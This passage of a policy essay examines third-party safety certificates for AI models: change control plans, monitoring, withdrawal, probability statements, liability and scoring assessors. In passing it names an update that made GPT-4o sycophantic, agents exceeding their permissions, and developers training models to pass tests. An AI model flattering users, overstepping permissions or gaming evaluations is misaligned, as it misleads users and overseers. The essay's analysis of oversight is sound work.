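Certificates that expire sooner cost more. Renewing an AAL-1 audit every four months would cost $900,000 to $1.8 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' estimates, which a leading developer could easily afford but a small one might not. Time is a tighter limit than money. If an audit takes three months and the certificate lasts four, the assessor has to start the next audit a month after finishing the last. It would then make more sense to keep an assessor at the developer permanently, as at AAL-3.

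### Changes approved in advance

If every update voided a certificate, it might last only a few days. But a certificate that ignored updates would have still covered GPT-4o after an update made it sycophantic. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to be downgraded automatically after a material change, but acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a capability change should trigger a new review.

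The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a working method for handling changes to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers propose a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again.

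In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test. They then set out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. They also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it to read images from a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of the strokes in 1,000 scans that were not used to develop it, without getting worse on images from the old scanners. If it found only 90%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Retraining the software to find tumors would need a separate application because that is a new purpose.

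The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the developer set out in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

An AI safety certificate could borrow this method for small updates. Model K's developer might get advance approval to make the model faster or improve its Spanish if each new version passed a fixed set of tests. The assessor would keep some of these tests secret so the developer could not train the model to pass them. Assessing changes together is also valuable because a combination of changes seems to have caused GPT-4o's sycophancy.

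The comparison is limited because stroke-detection software performs one task, for which doctors can establish the right answer. An update to a general-purpose model is harder to check, since the model has thousands of uses and the update may damage one that nobody thought to test. Change control plans therefore suit narrow products, such as a system that drafts prescriptions, better than the general-purpose models those products are built on, and a new flagship model should need a new certificate.

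### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approved changes still need checking after release, and some parts of a company and its systems change faster than others. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, training runs and releases when they happen, and the system's behavior continuously through automated monitoring.

Continuous monitoring could expose customers' private conversations. The developer could reduce that risk by running the assessor's software on its own computers and sending the assessor only totals, such as the number of attempts to write malicious code. The assessor would then need a way to confirm that the developer had not filtered the data first. Monitoring would also miss what people do with the answers they receive.

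Assessors could not rely on legally required incident reports alone. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026, one at RubyGems in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. Uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. An assessor's contract can avoid that uncertainty by listing the events the developer must report, including near misses.

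If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the assessor should have to withdraw the certificate. Accountants who examine a forecast disclaim any duty to update their reports, which is acceptable because they warn that actual results will usually differ. An assessor who certifies that an AI system will remain safe should not be able to disclaim that duty.

Suddenly withdrawing a certificate can cause harm. A hospital that relies on the system may have no staff free to take over its work, and an announcement that the safeguards have failed may attract attackers. The assessor could first suspend the certificate for new customers and let existing ones continue with extra checks. It could also withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the weakness. Neither risk justifies keeping the suspension secret, because customers would keep relying on a statement that the assessor no longer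 believed.

An AI system can keep running after its certificate is withdrawn. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies that people have downloaded. A certificate for a downloadable model should state that nobody can recall it.

### A probability instead of a pass

A certificate should state a probability, rather than the simple pass many readers want, so that readers can apply their own limits. An insurer can accept a 1% chance of a large claim if the premium is high enough, while a regulator may not accept the same chance of a disaster.

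The scale of the harm is easier to specify. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The figures match those in California's law. A severity limit also needs a probability, because almost any powerful model has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster that large.

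An assessor is more honest giving a range of probabilities, with the reasoning behind it, than a single figure or a word such as "low". Without a base rate, a figure such as 0.4% is falsely precise, because the assessor has probably multiplied several guesses to get it. The word "low" hides the same guesses, and one reader may take it to mean 0.1% and another 10%. If the range is too wide to support a decision, the regulator has learned that it must decide who should bear the uncertainty.

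A certificate must also state the period its probability covers. Model K's certificate lasts four months, so an upper figure of 1% amounts to about 3% over a year if the risk stays constant. An assessor could make any system look safer by certifying it for a shorter period. Requiring every assessor to publish the equivalent annual probability would prevent this.

### Liability

An assessor that charged $500,000 and was liable for any $1 billion disaster, even if it had not been careless, would lose money on average if the chance of disaster was above 0.05%. At the certificate's upper figure of 1%, the expected cost would be $10 million. Most assessors could not pay $1 billion, so liability would deter them less than these figures suggest.

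Capping liability at $20 million reduces an assessor's expected cost to at most $200,000, which it could pay from its fee or insure against. Within that cap, the assessor should be liable for carelessness but not for bad luck. A court can establish whether an assessor tested the right version, disclosed a known weakness or delayed withdrawing the certificate, but it would struggle to decide whether 0.5% had been the correct probability of something that then happened.

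The certificate should not shield the developer from liability. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation should not do so, and that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but says that liability, though vital, is not enough on its own. A certificate that protected developers in court would give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient assessor.

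### Why a track record is hard to earn

A well-written certificate shows readers what the assessor is claiming, but not whether the assessor is any good at making such claims. For that they need a record, and even a perfect one may mean little. If each certificate independently has a chance *p* of being followed by a disaster, the chance that 100 certificates pass without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰:

| True failure rate per certificate | Chance of no failures in 100 |
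|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

An assessor who has issued 100 certificates with no failures has good evidence that their failure rate is below 3%. But a rate of 1%, which would be alarmingly high if a failure meant disaster, would still produce no failures in 100 certificates more than a third of the time.

Even 100 certificates would take years to collect. If six leading developers each released four major models a year, the industry would produce 24 certificates a year and reach 100 in a little over four years. If three assessors shared the work equally, each would need more than 12 years to issue 100. Issuing three short certificates a year for each model would triple the count but add no evidence, because the models would be in use for the same total time. Successive models from the same developer also often share weaknesses, so their certificates would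 not be independent.

Quiet years also reward overconfidence. One way to score a forecaster is the logarithmic penalty:

penalty = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Two assessors each issue 100 certificates. The first puts the chance of failure at 0.1% every time and the second at 1%:

| | Total penalty with no failures | Total penalty with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor who said 0.1% | 0.1 | 7.0 |
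| Assessor who said 1% | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Until something goes wrong, the assessor who gives the lower risk estimate scores better, even if that estimate is too low. If the true rate is 1% per certificate, 100 certificates have a 37% chance of passing without an incident, which would leave the overconfident assessor still ahead. By then, developers would have had years to favor that assessor.

### Scoring assessors on smaller incidents

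Assessors could build a record much faster by also forecasting common problems. For each of 24 systems, an assessor might estimate every month the chance that someone will publish a working way around its safeguards that month. That makes 288 forecasts in a year. If the true chance is 20% a month, it will happen in about 58 of the 288 cases. An assessor who said 40% every time would have predicted about 115, and luck could not plausibly explain the difference.

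Assessors could also make forecasts about agents that exceed their permissions, updates that the developer has to reverse, and dangerous abilities that users discover within three months of release. There would be little reason to trust an assessor about disasters if they regularly misjudged these events. The shared repository planned in Paris could hold the forecasts, as long as assessors had to submit them before the results were known.

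Success at predicting small incidents is weaker evidence that an assessor can predict disasters, which may have different causes. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail during the same attack, and each fails in 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1% of attacks. But if a single trick defeats all three in 1% of attacks, and they otherwise fail independently at the same overall rate of 10% each, all three fail in about 1.1% of attacks, roughly 11 times as often. An assessor who assumed independence could predict each safeguard's failure rate correctly and still underestimate the rate of disasters by that factor.

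Assessors could look for this by also forecasting how often two safeguards fail together, which happens less often than a single failure but much more often than a disaster. If the safeguards were independent, any given pair would fail together in 1% of attacks. With the shared trick, it would be about 1.8%, and a few thousand test attacks would be enough to detect the difference. But the tests would have to include the trick, and an attacker may find it before the assessors do.

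Scoring would also give developers and assessors reasons to distort the data. An assessor who had predicted few incidents would benefit if the developer failed to report some, and so would the developer. A third party would have to decide what counts as an incident and collect the reports, including those from customers and outside researchers.
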